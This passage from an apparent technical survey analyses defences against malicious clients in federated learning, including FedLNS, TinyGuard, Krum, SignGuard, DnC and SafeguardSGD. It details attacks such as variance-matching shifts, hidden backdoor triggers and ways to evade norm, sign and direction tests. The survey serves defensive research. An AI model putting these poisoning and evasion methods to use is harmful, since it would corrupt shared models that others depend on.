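The researchers also tested the two measures separately against noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89 per cent with the norm alone and 83 per cent with the sign measure alone. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, it was 84 and 68 per cent. The norm was therefore more useful against noise, as the geometry of long random vectors suggests, but the sign measure did better against subtler attacks. The researchers did not test plain scaling by a positive factor, which the sign measure could not detect because such scaling leaves the signs unchanged.

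The score in step 3 combines a robust centre with a spread that outliers can inflate, but it can still detect attackers who all send the same extreme value. With the median as the centre, each of k identical outliers among n clients scores n/√(k(n − k)), which is never below 2 and is 2.4 for 12 outliers among 51 clients. Xu and colleagues set the radius for the norm to 1 or 2, depending on the dataset, so the test catches these attackers. A radius of 3 would miss the 12 in this example. The small radius compensates for the inflated spread, although a radius of 1 also excludes about a third of normally distributed honest values.

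Attackers can exploit the standard deviation by sending different values. Suppose one of the 12 attackers in the model round sends an update of length 1,000 as a decoy, and the other 11 scale their updates to length 100. The decoy raises the standard deviation of the lengths to about 141. The server drops the decoy, which scores 7.1, but the other 11 score (100 − 1.4)/141 ≈ 0.7 and pass, even with a radius of 1, although their updates are about 70 times as long as honest ones. Their signs are also normal, so both checks accept them, and together they push the average by more than 15 times the honest step. The server could close this gap by replacing the standard deviation with the MAD, which changes one line of the algorithm. Each of the 11 would then score several thousand.

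*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies median and MAD scores to language models. It scores only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through each block of the network and contain few parameters. For each of these parameters, the server measures how far a client's change is from the median, in units of the MAD. The median of these distances is the client's deviation score. The server then uses a statistical model to determine whether the clients in the round form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group with the lower deviation, so the method needs neither a cut-off nor the number of attackers.

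In FedLNS, the server stores each client's latest values and computes the median and MAD from this bank, so the test is not strictly per-round. A single round may be too small a sample. The FedLNS experiments had 200 clients, up to 80 of them malicious, and drew 20 at random per round. With 80 malicious clients, about one round in nine has a malicious majority, and the median of that round alone would describe the attackers. Waiting to screen until the bank held 150 clients, instead of screening immediately, lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) over the first ten screened rounds by 11 to 75 per cent, depending on the model.

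The malicious clients in these experiments trained on random wrong words. As their share rose from 0 to 40 per cent, the perplexity of a GPT-style model rose by 3 per cent with FedLNS, 17 per cent with Multi-Krum, 18 per cent with the median of each parameter and 28 per cent with plain averaging. Li and colleagues did not test noise or scaling. Scaling a whole update would enlarge its normalisation values, so the test should detect large scaling factors. But a client could add noise to every parameter outside the normalisation layers without changing its score.

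### TinyGuard's fingerprints

TinyGuard (Mahdavi et al., 2026) condenses the whole update into a fingerprint of a few summary numbers and keeps no records. The fingerprint includes the statistics listed earlier, such as the norm, each layer's share of it, and the skewness and sparsity of the entries. It also includes the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), the largest absolute value, and the k largest entries' share of the L1 norm.

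The server takes the median of each feature across clients and computes each client's Euclidean distance from this median fingerprint. To get each client's score, it subtracts the median distance from the client's distance and divides by the MAD of the distances. A client is suspect if its score exceeds the median score plus λ times the MAD of the scores. This cut-off equals λ because the scores have a median of 0 and a MAD of 1. The server drops the suspect clients' updates and averages the rest as usual.

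The main experiments used 50 clients, 20 per cent of them Byzantine, with unequal data. The scaling attack multiplied updates by 5. Mahdavi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). They also trained ViT-Small, an image model with 22 million parameters, on Fashion-MNIST. For ViT-Small, the clients trained and sent to the server only LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices with 220,000 parameters in total. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

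| Model and data | Attack | TinyGuard | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Noise | 97.7 | 71.8 | 96.3 |
| Small network, MNIST | Scaling | 96.9 | 93.3 | 96.4 |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 79.6 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | Scaling | 78.8 | 59.2 | 78.1 |
| ViT-Small with LoRA, Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 72.2 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| ViT-Small with LoRA, Fashion-MNIST | Scaling | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.5 |

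TinyGuard and the trimmed mean differ by at most 1.4 points. Krum does much worse in four of the six cases, probably because it relies on a single client's update when clients hold different data. Multi-Krum would have been a fairer comparison.

The noise results are good evidence for the test. With FoolsGold, another rule in the comparison, which checks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, ViT-Small reached only 10.4 per cent accuracy under noise, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The noise was therefore strong enough to ruin training, but TinyGuard withstood it.

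The scaling results are much weaker evidence for the tests. If ten of 50 clients multiply honest updates by 5, the plain average becomes (40 + 50)/50 = 1.8 times the honest step, in the right direction. Training may well still work without any defence. On ViT-Small, all four rules ended with accuracy between 68.1 and 68.5 per cent, which suggests the attack had little effect there. The accuracy tables have no column for plain averaging under attack, so they do not show how much the filter contributed.

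TinyGuard's computational advantage over Krum also depends on the setting. For 50 clients sending 220,000 numbers each, Krum's 1,225 pairwise distances take only about 270 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. The difference becomes important with full updates of very large models or with thousands of clients. Mahdavi and colleagues themselves found comparable total running times in some cases with small networks.

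#### Features on different scales

As printed, the algorithm adds up squared differences between features without first putting them on a common scale. In the model round, an honest update has an L1 norm of about 115, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 between clients. The standard deviation is only 0.009 for the L2 norm and a few hundredths at most for the other features, so more than 99 per cent of an honest client's squared distance comes from the L1 norm. The imbalance grows with the number of parameters. If honest updates keep the same L2 length as parameters are added, the spread of the L1 norm stays about the same, while the spread of the L2 norm shrinks.

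This doesn't matter for noise and scaling, because both raise the L1 norm. Noise with τ = 0.05 raises it to about 415, and scaling by a factor of 10 raises it to about 1,150. But the algorithm is then little more than a norm test, because the layer shares, skewness and sparsity add almost nothing. Computing a robust score for each feature before combining the scores would solve the problem. The experiments may have included this step, but the published algorithm does not.

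#### A precision of 0.80

Mahdavi and colleagues cite their stable precision of about 0.80 as evidence that the method is robust. They measured precision only under sign flipping, in which a client reverses its update. It stayed between 0.798 and 0.811 in every test, whether they used 50 or 150 clients, set λ to 2.5 or 10, or made the clients' data much more unequal. They say these tests used MNIST, but the baseline accuracy of 67.8 per cent matches the ViT-Small result on Fashion-MNIST rather than the small network's 95.3 per cent on MNIST.

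The paper does not define precision, so its figure of 0.80 could mean several things. Under the usual definition, the share of flagged clients that are Byzantine, 0.80 would be a respectable result, since flagging clients at random would give 0.20 when a fifth of them are Byzantine. But the figure could instead be accuracy, or the share of kept clients that are honest. A test that flagged nobody would score 0.80 on either measure, because 80 per cent of the clients in these experiments are honest.

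The stability makes this more likely, because raising λ from 2.5 to 10 should remove most false alarms and so raise precision, unless the wrongly flagged honest clients were as far out as the attackers. A plain reversal is also hard to detect from the fingerprint, because the update −h has the same norms, layer shares, variance and sparsity as h, and only the mean and skewness of its entries change sign. High accuracy does not settle the question either. If ten of 50 clients send −h and the server removes none, the average is still (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6 times the honest step, so the model keeps learning, but more slowly.

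Mahdavi and colleagues do not report recall for any attack. Kim and colleagues report it for their own detector, which rejected 95.2 per cent of malicious clients and 1.65 per cent of honest ones. These figures pool all six of their backdoor attacks, and the detector needs ten clean images on the server. A direct comparison of per-round tests would need separate recall and false positive rates for noise and scaling, at several strengths of each attack.

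## The case that variance-matching attackers pass per-round tests

The tests described so far flag updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker can try to pass them by staying close. Baruch and colleagues proposed such an attack in 2019. The attacker estimates how much honest clients differ on each parameter, shifts every parameter by a small multiple of that spread, and repeats the shift in the same direction every round. They argued that this evades every defence then known, because all of them tested each round separately and relied on harmful updates containing large changes.

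### Building the update

In each round, the attacker takes four steps.

1. The m corrupted clients train honestly on their own data but hold back the results.
2. The attacker computes the mean μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of every parameter across these m results.
3. It adds zσ_j to every mean, or subtracts it from every mean, using the same multiple z throughout.
4. All m clients send the resulting vector.

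The attacker uses its own clients as the sample, so it never needs to see an honest client's update. With 12 corrupted clients, its estimate of a mean is typically off by σ_j/√12 ≈ 0.29σ_j, and its estimate of σ_j by about a fifth.

This only works if the corrupted clients' data resemble everyone else's. Baruch and colleagues studied distributed training in which each client receives a random portion of one dataset. In federated learning, clients hold different data, so a dozen corrupted clients may be a poor sample. But these differences also increase σ_j, which lets the attacker shift updates further without failing the test. In the abstract of the conference version, Baruch and colleagues state that the attack requires sufficiently high variance between clients.

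### The largest z

The attacker wants to report a value as far from the honest mean as possible that is still the median of all the clients' values. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are corrupted and all report the same value. A majority is 26, so for that value to be the median, the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie even further from the mean on the same side. In a normal distribution, 4 per cent of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4 per cent of 50 is two, so Baruch and colleagues arrive at z = 1.75.

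In general, the attacker needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest clients beyond its value, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It picks the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

This calculation makes z too large. Only the 26 honest values follow the distribution, and 4 per cent of 26 is about one. The chance that at least two of them lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations is only about 28 per cent. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, cite the conference version for a different condition:

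Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − m).

It divides by the number of honest clients, which gives z ≈ 1.43 for the same example. On average, two of the 26 honest values then lie further out.

The experiments had 51 clients, of which 12 were usually corrupted. With these numbers, the attacker needs 14 honest clients whose values are farther from the mean than its own, so the original formula gives z ≈ 0.60 and the later one gives 0.36. But Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 and z = 1.5. They justified these values by citing the z = 1.75 from the example, which assumes twice as many attackers.

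The attack can still work when z exceeds the formula's limit. With 12 of 51 clients at z = 1, the attackers' value is no longer the median, but the median still moves by about 0.4σ_j, as it would for any 12 values far enough out on one side. The formula gives the largest z at which attackers control the median, which is not necessarily the z at which a test detects them.

### The attack in the model round

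In the model round, σ_j is 0.01 for all 10,000 parameters, so the shift has length z × 0.01 × √10,000 = z. If the entries of μ are positive and negative in roughly equal measure, the shift is nearly perpendicular to μ, and the malicious update has squared length 1 + z². Its squared distance to an honest update is also 1 + z², because the honest deviation has squared length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the shift. Its dot product with an honest update is 1, which comes from μ.

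At z = 1, this gives a norm of √2 ≈ 1.41, a distance of 1.41 and a cosine of 1/(1.41 × 1.41) = 0.5. Two honest clients have the same values, so a server that compares each update with the honest ones on these three measures cannot distinguish the attacker from an honest client.

The table also shows Krum scores. Blanchard and colleagues' original version scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 (here 37) nearest other updates.

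| z | Norm | Cosine with an honest client | Distance to an honest client | Attacker's Krum score | Honest client's Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 28 | 63 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 52 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 85 | 74 |

At z = 1, an attacker's nearest neighbours are 11 identical copies at distance zero and 26 honest updates at squared distance 2, so its score is 52. An honest client has 37 neighbours at squared distance 2 and scores 74. Krum therefore selects the malicious update, which has the lower score. The attacker loses this advantage when 26(1 + z²) reaches 74, at z ≈ 1.36. The version of Krum that counts the update itself and averages over 39 entries also selects the malicious update at z = 1, where the attacker scores 1.4 and an honest client scores 1.9.

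The row for z = 0.3 shows that a very cautious attack can stand out because the malicious update lacks the random deviation that every honest update has, so it is too short and agrees too well with the others. A norm test that flags only long updates would let it pass, but one that also flags short updates would catch it in this round. For larger z, a norm test that uses the median, the MAD and a cut-off of 3.5 accepts updates up to z ≈ 1.06.

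Estimating μ from 12 clients instead of knowing it adds about 1/12 to the squared length. The attacker can compensate by lowering z from 1 to 0.96, so not seeing the honest updates weakens the attack only slightly here.

The shift that most directly cancels the honest step is easier to detect than the uniform one. To produce it, an attacker would subtract zσ_j where μ_j is positive and add it where μ_j is negative. At z = 1, this update would still be 1.41 from each honest one, and its Krum score would still be 52. But if the entries of μ follow a normal distribution, its norm would fall to about 0.64 and its cosine with honest clients' updates to about 0.22.

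### Accuracy under attack

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a shift does when all 51 clients apply it to every parameter and the results are averaged without any defence. The models were small even for 2019, with one hidden layer for MNIST and seven layers for CIFAR-10.

| Shift by every client | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ_j | 89.0% | 28.4% |
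| 1σ_j | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ_j | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task, because client updates vary more on a harder task and σ_j is larger relative to the honest step.

They then corrupted 20 per cent of the clients at z = 1 on CIFAR-10 and compared plain averaging, Krum, Bulyan and a trimmed mean that averages the n − 2m values nearest the median. Bulyan selects n − 2m updates by applying Krum repeatedly, then takes this trimmed mean of each of their parameters. The reported accuracy drops were 28 per cent for averaging, 45 for the trimmed mean, 52 for Bulyan and 66 for Krum. These must be relative to the baseline, because a model with 59.6 per cent accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points.

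The next table shows the accuracy after each drop and how far 12 attackers at z = 1 would move each rule's result in the model round.

| Rule | Shift of the result in the model round | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.24 | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean around the median | about 0.6 | about 33% |
| Bulyan | almost 1 | about 29% |
| Krum | 1 | about 20% |

The two columns have the same order. Averaging uses all 51 updates, 12 of them malicious. The trimmed mean keeps only 27 values per parameter, about ten of them from attackers. Bulyan selects 27 updates, including all 12 malicious ones, and then averages the three values around their median. For about 70 per cent of the parameters, that median is the attackers' value. Krum outputs a malicious update. Its 20 per cent is close to the 20.9 per cent reached when every client was malicious, as expected if Krum selected the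 attackers in nearly every round.

The defences amplified this attack by discarding honest updates far from the centre and giving more weight to the attackers near it. Krum's accuracy fell by 33 per cent with only 5 per cent of clients corrupted.

On MNIST, with 12 corrupted clients and z = 1.5, the ranking was the same, and averaging lost little accuracy. Krum again selected the malicious update, although in the model round it would do so only up to z ≈ 1.36. The difference may arise because honest updates are unevenly spread. An attacker needs only its 26 nearest honest neighbours to fill its list, while an honest client needs almost all the other honest clients, including distant ones.

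Plain averaging is still no solution, since a single client can set the average to any value. Baruch and colleagues also suggest a hybrid attack where one client sends an enormous update to corrupt the average while the others shift their parameters, so the server would have to resist both at once.

#### Backdoors within the honest range

An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the same range. The attacker trains a model on the backdoor with an extra penalty for moving parameters by more than zσ_j, then clips every parameter to within zσ_j of its mean. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make the model assign class 0 to any image with a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner. With 12 of 51 clients and z = 0.2, the attack succeeded on 81 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with the square under the trimmed mean, 84 per cent under Bulyan and 95 per cent under Krum, but only 7 per cent under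 plain averaging. Accuracy on normal images was 52 to 56 per cent with the three defences, which a server operator who doesn't know what accuracy to expect could easily accept.

Plain averaging did not always protect the model from this attack. When the researchers raised z to 1 on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the backdoor worked on every triggered image, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 95.6 per cent.

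### Small reversed updates

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) describe a different attack that exploits the same weakness in Krum. The attackers compute the mean honest gradient, reverse it and multiply it by a factor ε. Xie et al. observe that the theory behind robust rules only bounds the distance between the output and the honest mean. For training to make progress, the output must also point in broadly the same direction as the true gradient, with a non-negative dot product between them. When the honest gradient is short, an output can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

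Their example for Krum has one parameter and nine clients. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22. Three attackers each send −0.1. For each value, Krum adds up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours.

- An attacker has two copies of its value at distance 0 and the honest values 0 and 0.02 at distances 0.1 and 0.12. Its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244.
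- The honest client that sent 0 has one neighbour at distance 0.02 and three attackers at distance 0.1. Its score is 0.0004 + 0.03 = 0.0304.
- The other honest clients score between 0.0436 and 0.4320.

Krum selects −0.1, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. A test based on the median and the MAD wouldn't help. The median of the nine values is 0.02 and the MAD is 0.12, so the attackers have robust scores of about −0.7, while the honest client that sent 0.5 scores 2.7 and looks more suspicious.

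On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them hostile, Krum failed for small values of ε, including 1, but withstood ε = 10. Xie and colleagues say this explains why Krum withstood a similar attack in Blanchard and colleagues' experiments, where the attackers greatly enlarged the reversed gradient. The median of each parameter, by contrast, was most vulnerable to large reversed gradients. These tests are harsh because 44 per cent of clients were hostile for Krum and 48 per cent for the median.

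With many parameters, this attack is much easier to detect than variance-matching. In the model round, Krum would select −εμ as long as ε is below about 0.36. But such an update has a length of at most 0.36, compared with 1.41 for an honest one, and a cosine of −0.71 with honest updates. Simple tests of length and direction would catch it, so its success against Krum does not show that per-round tests in general must fail.

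A NeurIPS reviewer of the variance-matching paper by Baruch and colleagues raised a more basic objection, suggesting that it might be a tautology to show that defences fail outside the assumptions they were built on. The objection would be stronger if those assumptions normally held. Krum's convergence guarantee requires the spread of honest gradients to be small compared with the length of the mean gradient. As Xie and colleagues point out, that length approaches zero as training converges, but the spread does not disappear as long as clients compute gradients from random samples of data. The guarantee therefore applies less as training converges.

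### Detecting identical updates

In the attack as published, all corrupted clients send the same vector, so the distance between any two of them is 0 and their cosine is 1. Two honest clients in the model round are 1.41 apart with a cosine of 0.5. A server that checks for exact duplicates would therefore find all 12 attackers. It would need to compare clients with each other, because at z = 1 comparing each client with the honest average does not distinguish attackers from honest clients.

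Attackers can easily avoid a search for duplicates when the server uses Krum. Baruch and colleagues note that only one client needs to send the malicious update, since Krum selects only one. In the model round, a lone attacker has a Krum score of 37(1 + z²), below the honest clients' 74 for any z under 1. At z = 0.9, its update is 5 per cent shorter than an honest one. That difference stands out in the model but would not among clients whose update lengths vary by 10 per cent.

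Each attacker can also add its own random noise. If the attackers' common shift has length z and each one's noise has squared length 1 − z², every malicious update again has a norm of 1.41, a distance of 1.41 to honest clients and a cosine of 0.5 with them. The attackers still get better Krum scores than the honest clients, at 74 − 22z². The distance between two attackers rises from zero to √(2(1 − z²)). For z = 0.7, that is about 1.0, so the attackers still form a visibly tighter group than the honest clients. For z = 0.3, it is 1.35, and the difference from 1.41 would still be measurable in the model round, where honest distances vary by only 0.01, but variation among real clients with different data could hide it.

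### Counting signs

SignGuard, the method of Xu, Huang and colleagues, uses the share of positive entries in an update, which norms and distances don't measure. Adding zσ_j to every parameter makes many negative entries positive, and subtracting it does the reverse. In the model round, if the entries of μ are normally distributed, about 50 per cent of an honest update's entries are positive, compared with 84 per cent of a malicious update's at z = 1 and 62 per cent at z = 0.3.

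SignGuard works as follows.

1. The server keeps updates whose norm is between 0.1 and 3 times the median norm.
2. It picks a random 10 per cent of the parameters and computes each client's shares of positive, negative and zero entries.
3. It groups the clients by these shares with a clustering method that needs no preset number of groups, and keeps the largest group.
4. It averages the updates that pass both filters, after shortening any that are longer than the median norm.

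A sample of 1,000 parameters is enough to detect the attacker in the model round. The share of positive entries in an honest update has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so even the attacker's 62 per cent at z = 0.3 is about nine standard deviations from the honest mean.

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard in 2021 with 50 clients, ten of them hostile. They divided the data at random and set z = 0.3. They compared SignGuard with other rules, including DnC, which looks for a common direction and is explained in the next part. AG-News is a set of news articles on four topics. The table shows the best accuracy during training, in per cent.

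| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 99.2 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| Averaging | 84.5 | 79.8 | 55.9 | 79.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.5 | 54.3 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| Median of each parameter | 74.4 | 45.1 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 90.0 | 72.2 | 42.6 | 73.0 |
| Bulyan | 98.9 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| DnC | 99.1 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 76.6 |
| SignGuard | 99.2 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

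SignGuard practically eliminated the attack's effect on all four tasks. On CIFAR-10, it rejected every malicious update and about 5 per cent of the honest ones, so variance-matching does not pass every per-round test. The sign counts contributed most to the defence. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of the components, accuracy was 57 per cent with the norm limits alone, 88 per cent with clustering alone, and 93 per cent with both.

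The results also qualify the finding that plain averaging is the best defence against this attack. Bulyan did better than averaging on every task here, although it had done worse in 2019. Averaging lost 37 percentage points on CIFAR-10, even though ten of 50 clients at z = 0.3 move the average by only 0.06σ_j. This is probably because each client computed its gradient from a single small batch, which makes σ_j large compared with the honest step.

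SignGuard depends on the attacker shifting all parameters in the same direction. Attackers could instead agree on a secret pattern that adds zσ_j to a random half of the parameters and subtracts it from the rest. In the model round, the share of positive entries would then return to 50 per cent, while the norm, the cosine and the distances would stay the same. The attackers could keep the pattern throughout training so that the shifts still add up. An experiment would have to show whether this pattern harms a real network as much as a uniform shift. Xu and colleagues didn't test it and left attacks adapted to their method for future work.

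In the CIFAR-10 network, positive and negative entries are about equally common, so reversing an update hardly changes the sign counts that SignGuard checks. In the SignGuard paper's own tests, the defence kept 39 per cent of the reversed updates that attackers sent. A variant that also compares cosine similarity kept only 10 per cent, but it rejected about a quarter of the honest updates.

### Finding a common direction

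The attackers' shifts add up only if they push in the same direction, whatever pattern of signs the attackers choose. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed divide-and-conquer (DnC), a method that searches for that direction.

The server first picks a subset of the parameters, because using all of them would take too much computation in a large model. It then finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most, the leading singular vector. It projects each update onto this direction and discards a fixed share of the clients, those with the largest projections. The reasoning is that a malicious update can do much harm only if it deviates clearly from the honest ones along some direction.

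In the model round, honest deviations spread over 10,000 dimensions. Along any direction, the squared deviations of the 39 honest clients from the mean add up to at most about 1.1. Twelve attackers with a common shift of length z produce a sum of about

(12 × 39/51)z² + 0.24 ≈ 9.2z² + 0.24

along the direction that separates the two groups. At z = 1 that is about 9.4, far more than any random direction has. The leading singular vector therefore points along the attackers' shift. Projected onto it, the two groups lie about 1 apart, while honest clients differ from one another by only about 0.01. DnC would remove all 12 attackers, although each has an ordinary norm and ordinary distances to honest clients.

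At z = 0.3, the same sum is only about 1.07. The common shift no longer stands out from random variation, and DnC may test the wrong direction. With ten attackers among 50 clients, as in the SignGuard experiments, the sum would be about 0.9. This may explain why DnC matched SignGuard on MNIST in those experiments but did worse than plain averaging on the other three tasks. Deviations among real honest clients make the problem harder, because they are larger in some directions than others and can produce a leading direction of their own.

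Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report much better results for DnC. With a fifth of the clients hostile, it cut the largest accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 from 36.8 percentage points under earlier defences to 6.1 with one network, and from 32.5 to 6.3 with another. The worst attack was one they had designed against DnC. The attacks they tested were designed to push as far as possible, so their direction should be easier for DnC to find than that of a cautious 0.3σ_j shift.

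DnC's theoretical guarantee requires honest updates to be independent and follow the same distribution, so it doesn't cover clients with different kinds of data. DnC also removes a fixed share of clients even in rounds without attackers. Xu and colleagues found another weakness using an attack in which half of the hostile clients send the variance-matching update and the other half send updates that make the average across all clients equal to it. DnC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 36.6 per cent, while SignGuard's stayed at 92.5 per cent. This is plausibly because DnC measures deviations from the average, so the variance-matching clients lie exactly at the centre and have projections of zero.

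#### A shift that leaves the geometry unchanged

Norms, distances, cosines and singular values depend only on the dot products between updates. In the model round, attackers can reproduce all the dot products of honest clients and still push the model in a direction they choose.

Each of the 12 attackers sends μ plus a deviation of length 1. They make their deviations perpendicular to one another, as honest deviations nearly are, but with a sum that points in the chosen direction. The sum of 12 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √12 ≈ 3.5, so the attackers deviate by an average of 3.5/12 ≈ 0.29 along that direction. No test that uses only lengths, angles or singular values can distinguish these clients from honest ones. If the attackers also mix positive and negative shifts, the sign counts stay normal.

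Matching the variance weakens the attack. The average of all 51 updates moves by 3.5/51 ≈ 0.07, compared with 0.24 for identical attackers at z = 1. Twelve honest clients would move it just as far, so the two cases look the same within a single round. But honest deviations point in a different random direction each round, so over 100 rounds they add up to a length of only about 0.7. The attackers' deviations keep the same direction and add up to 6.8, provided the honest updates do not pull the model back.

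### A lower bound for rules without memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves a theorem that limits a much broader class of defences, the permutation-invariant methods, whose result stays the same if the clients' updates are shuffled within each round. The class includes all rules that use only the current round, such as averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan, SignGuard and DnC. It also includes methods that store past updates but not which client sent them.

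The theorem concerns strongly convex problems, in which the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as the parabola (μ/2)x². The constant μ here measures this curvature and has nothing to do with the mean update. Let σ² be the largest variance of an honest client's gradient as a whole, let δ be the share of Byzantine clients, and let t be the number of rounds. If δn is at least 4(1 + ln t), then for every permutation-invariant method there is a problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

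δσ²/μ.

Running more rounds does not remove this error, and adding clients does not help if the Byzantine share stays the same. The error shrinks when honest gradients vary less, for example because each client uses more data per step. It grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

#### The proof

The proof constructs two training problems with a single parameter x that look identical to the server but have different solutions.

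1. In the first problem, all clients are honest. A client's gradient is usually μx, but with a small probability p = δ/6 it is μx − σ/√p. These rare values are correct and carry information. They move the minimum of the loss from 0 to σ√p/μ.
2. In the second problem, the minimum is at 0 and every honest client always sends μx. In each round, some of the Byzantine clients send μx − σ/√p, with the same frequency as the rare values in the first problem.

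With probability at least one half, the number of rare values never exceeds the number of Byzantine clients in any round. In that case, the server receives the same lists of numbers in both problems, and the only difference is which client sent which number. A permutation-invariant method returns the same answer for both problems, so it is wrong in at least one. The loss from choosing the wrong minimum is proportional to σ²p/μ, and hence to δσ²/μ.

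With 12 Byzantine clients among 51, the condition δn ≥ 4(1 + ln t) holds for only seven rounds, but it is much stricter than the proof needs for these numbers. On average, two clients per round would send the rare value, and more than 12 would send it in fewer than one in ten million rounds. The same construction therefore works for any realistic length of training.

#### Convergence and detection

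Karimireddy and colleagues present the theorem as a formal version of the argument that small shifts add up over time, but the attackers in the proof send large outliers. With 12 of 51 clients Byzantine, the value they send is about 5σ away from the others. In the second problem, all honest clients send exactly the same number, so even a crude outlier test would find every attacker. However, the same test would also discard the honest rare values in the first problem, and training would miss the true minimum.

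The theorem therefore limits how closely these methods can converge in the worst case. It proves only that a bad problem exists for each method, so it does not show that the error is large on any particular real task. It also does not show that every variance-matching attack is undetectable, and SignGuard's results are compatible with it.

Rare but correct updates occur in practice. In an experiment without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. The two most common classes made up 75 per cent of the data. Krum and the median treated gradients from the other eight classes as outliers, so the models learned only the two most common classes and reached only 75 per cent accuracy.

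A permutation-invariant method ignores one difference between the two problems in the proof. In the first, the rare values come from different clients in every round, while in the second they always come from the same 12. A server that keeps records by client can detect this difference. Momentum and cumulative tests rely on it, so they need the Byzantine clients to stay the same throughout training. If attackers can take over different clients in each round, or return under new identities, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory.

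## The case for judging each client over many rounds

A variance-matching attacker adds the same small shift in every round. An honest client's deviations vary randomly from round to round and partly cancel, so summing each client's updates over many rounds separates the attacker from the honest clients. Over T rounds, a constant shift of zσ on one parameter adds up to zTσ, while honest deviations add up to only about √T σ. With z = 1, the sums after 100 rounds are 100σ for the attacker and about 10σ for an honest client. The ratio of the two sums is z√T, so an attacker who halves z can avoid detection for four times as many rounds, but not indefinitely.

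The same is true of whole updates. The table shows the distance between two clients' running sums if the model round repeats with fresh random deviations each time.

| Rounds added up | Two honest clients | Honest client and attacker, z = 1 | Honest client and attacker, z = 0.3 | Honest client and attacker with normal single-round geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
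| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 100.5 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

The last column covers the 12 attackers who reproduce all the lengths and angles of honest updates in each round. After 100 rounds, the sums of their updates are more than twice as far from honest sums as honest sums are from each other. The cautious attacker at z = 0.3 starts out suspiciously close to the others, looks normal around round 11, and stands out after that.

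An attacker could avoid this drift by changing direction, but the attack would then do little harm. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) tested this against the trimmed mean by reversing the variance-matching shift in every other round, and training converged normally. In the usual attack, the shift points in nearly the same direction from one round to the next, with an average cosine of 0.94 between consecutive rounds.

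### Running sums in SafeguardSGD

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea in SafeguardSGD, an algorithm for training in which every client sends a gradient in every round. The server starts with every client on a trusted list, then repeats the following steps.

1. It adds each client's new gradient to two running sums for that client, one over a short window of rounds and one over a long window. Each sum restarts from zero when its window ends.
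2. For each window, it looks for a reference client, whose sum lies within a threshold 𝔗 of the sums of more than half of all clients.
3. It removes from the list every client whose sum is more than 2𝔗 from the reference in either window. Removal is permanent.
4. It averages the gradients and updates the model. Clients that failed the test in this round still count in this average and drop out from the next round on.

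The factor of 2 in step 3 keeps honest clients on the list. Suppose every honest sum stays within distance r of the sum of the true gradients. Two honest sums are then at most 2r apart, so with 𝔗 = 2r any honest client qualifies as the reference. A Byzantine client can also become the reference, but only if its sum is within 2r of some honest client's, and therefore within 3r of the true sum. Every honest client is then at most 4r = 2𝔗 from the reference and stays on the list.

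The distance r grows with √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the accumulated effect of a constant shift must eventually exceed it. But the constants in the proof are very conservative, so in the model round, with a 1 per cent chance of error, attackers at z = 1 would stay on the list for roughly 4,700 rounds. Catching them sooner requires setting the server's thresholds by experiment.

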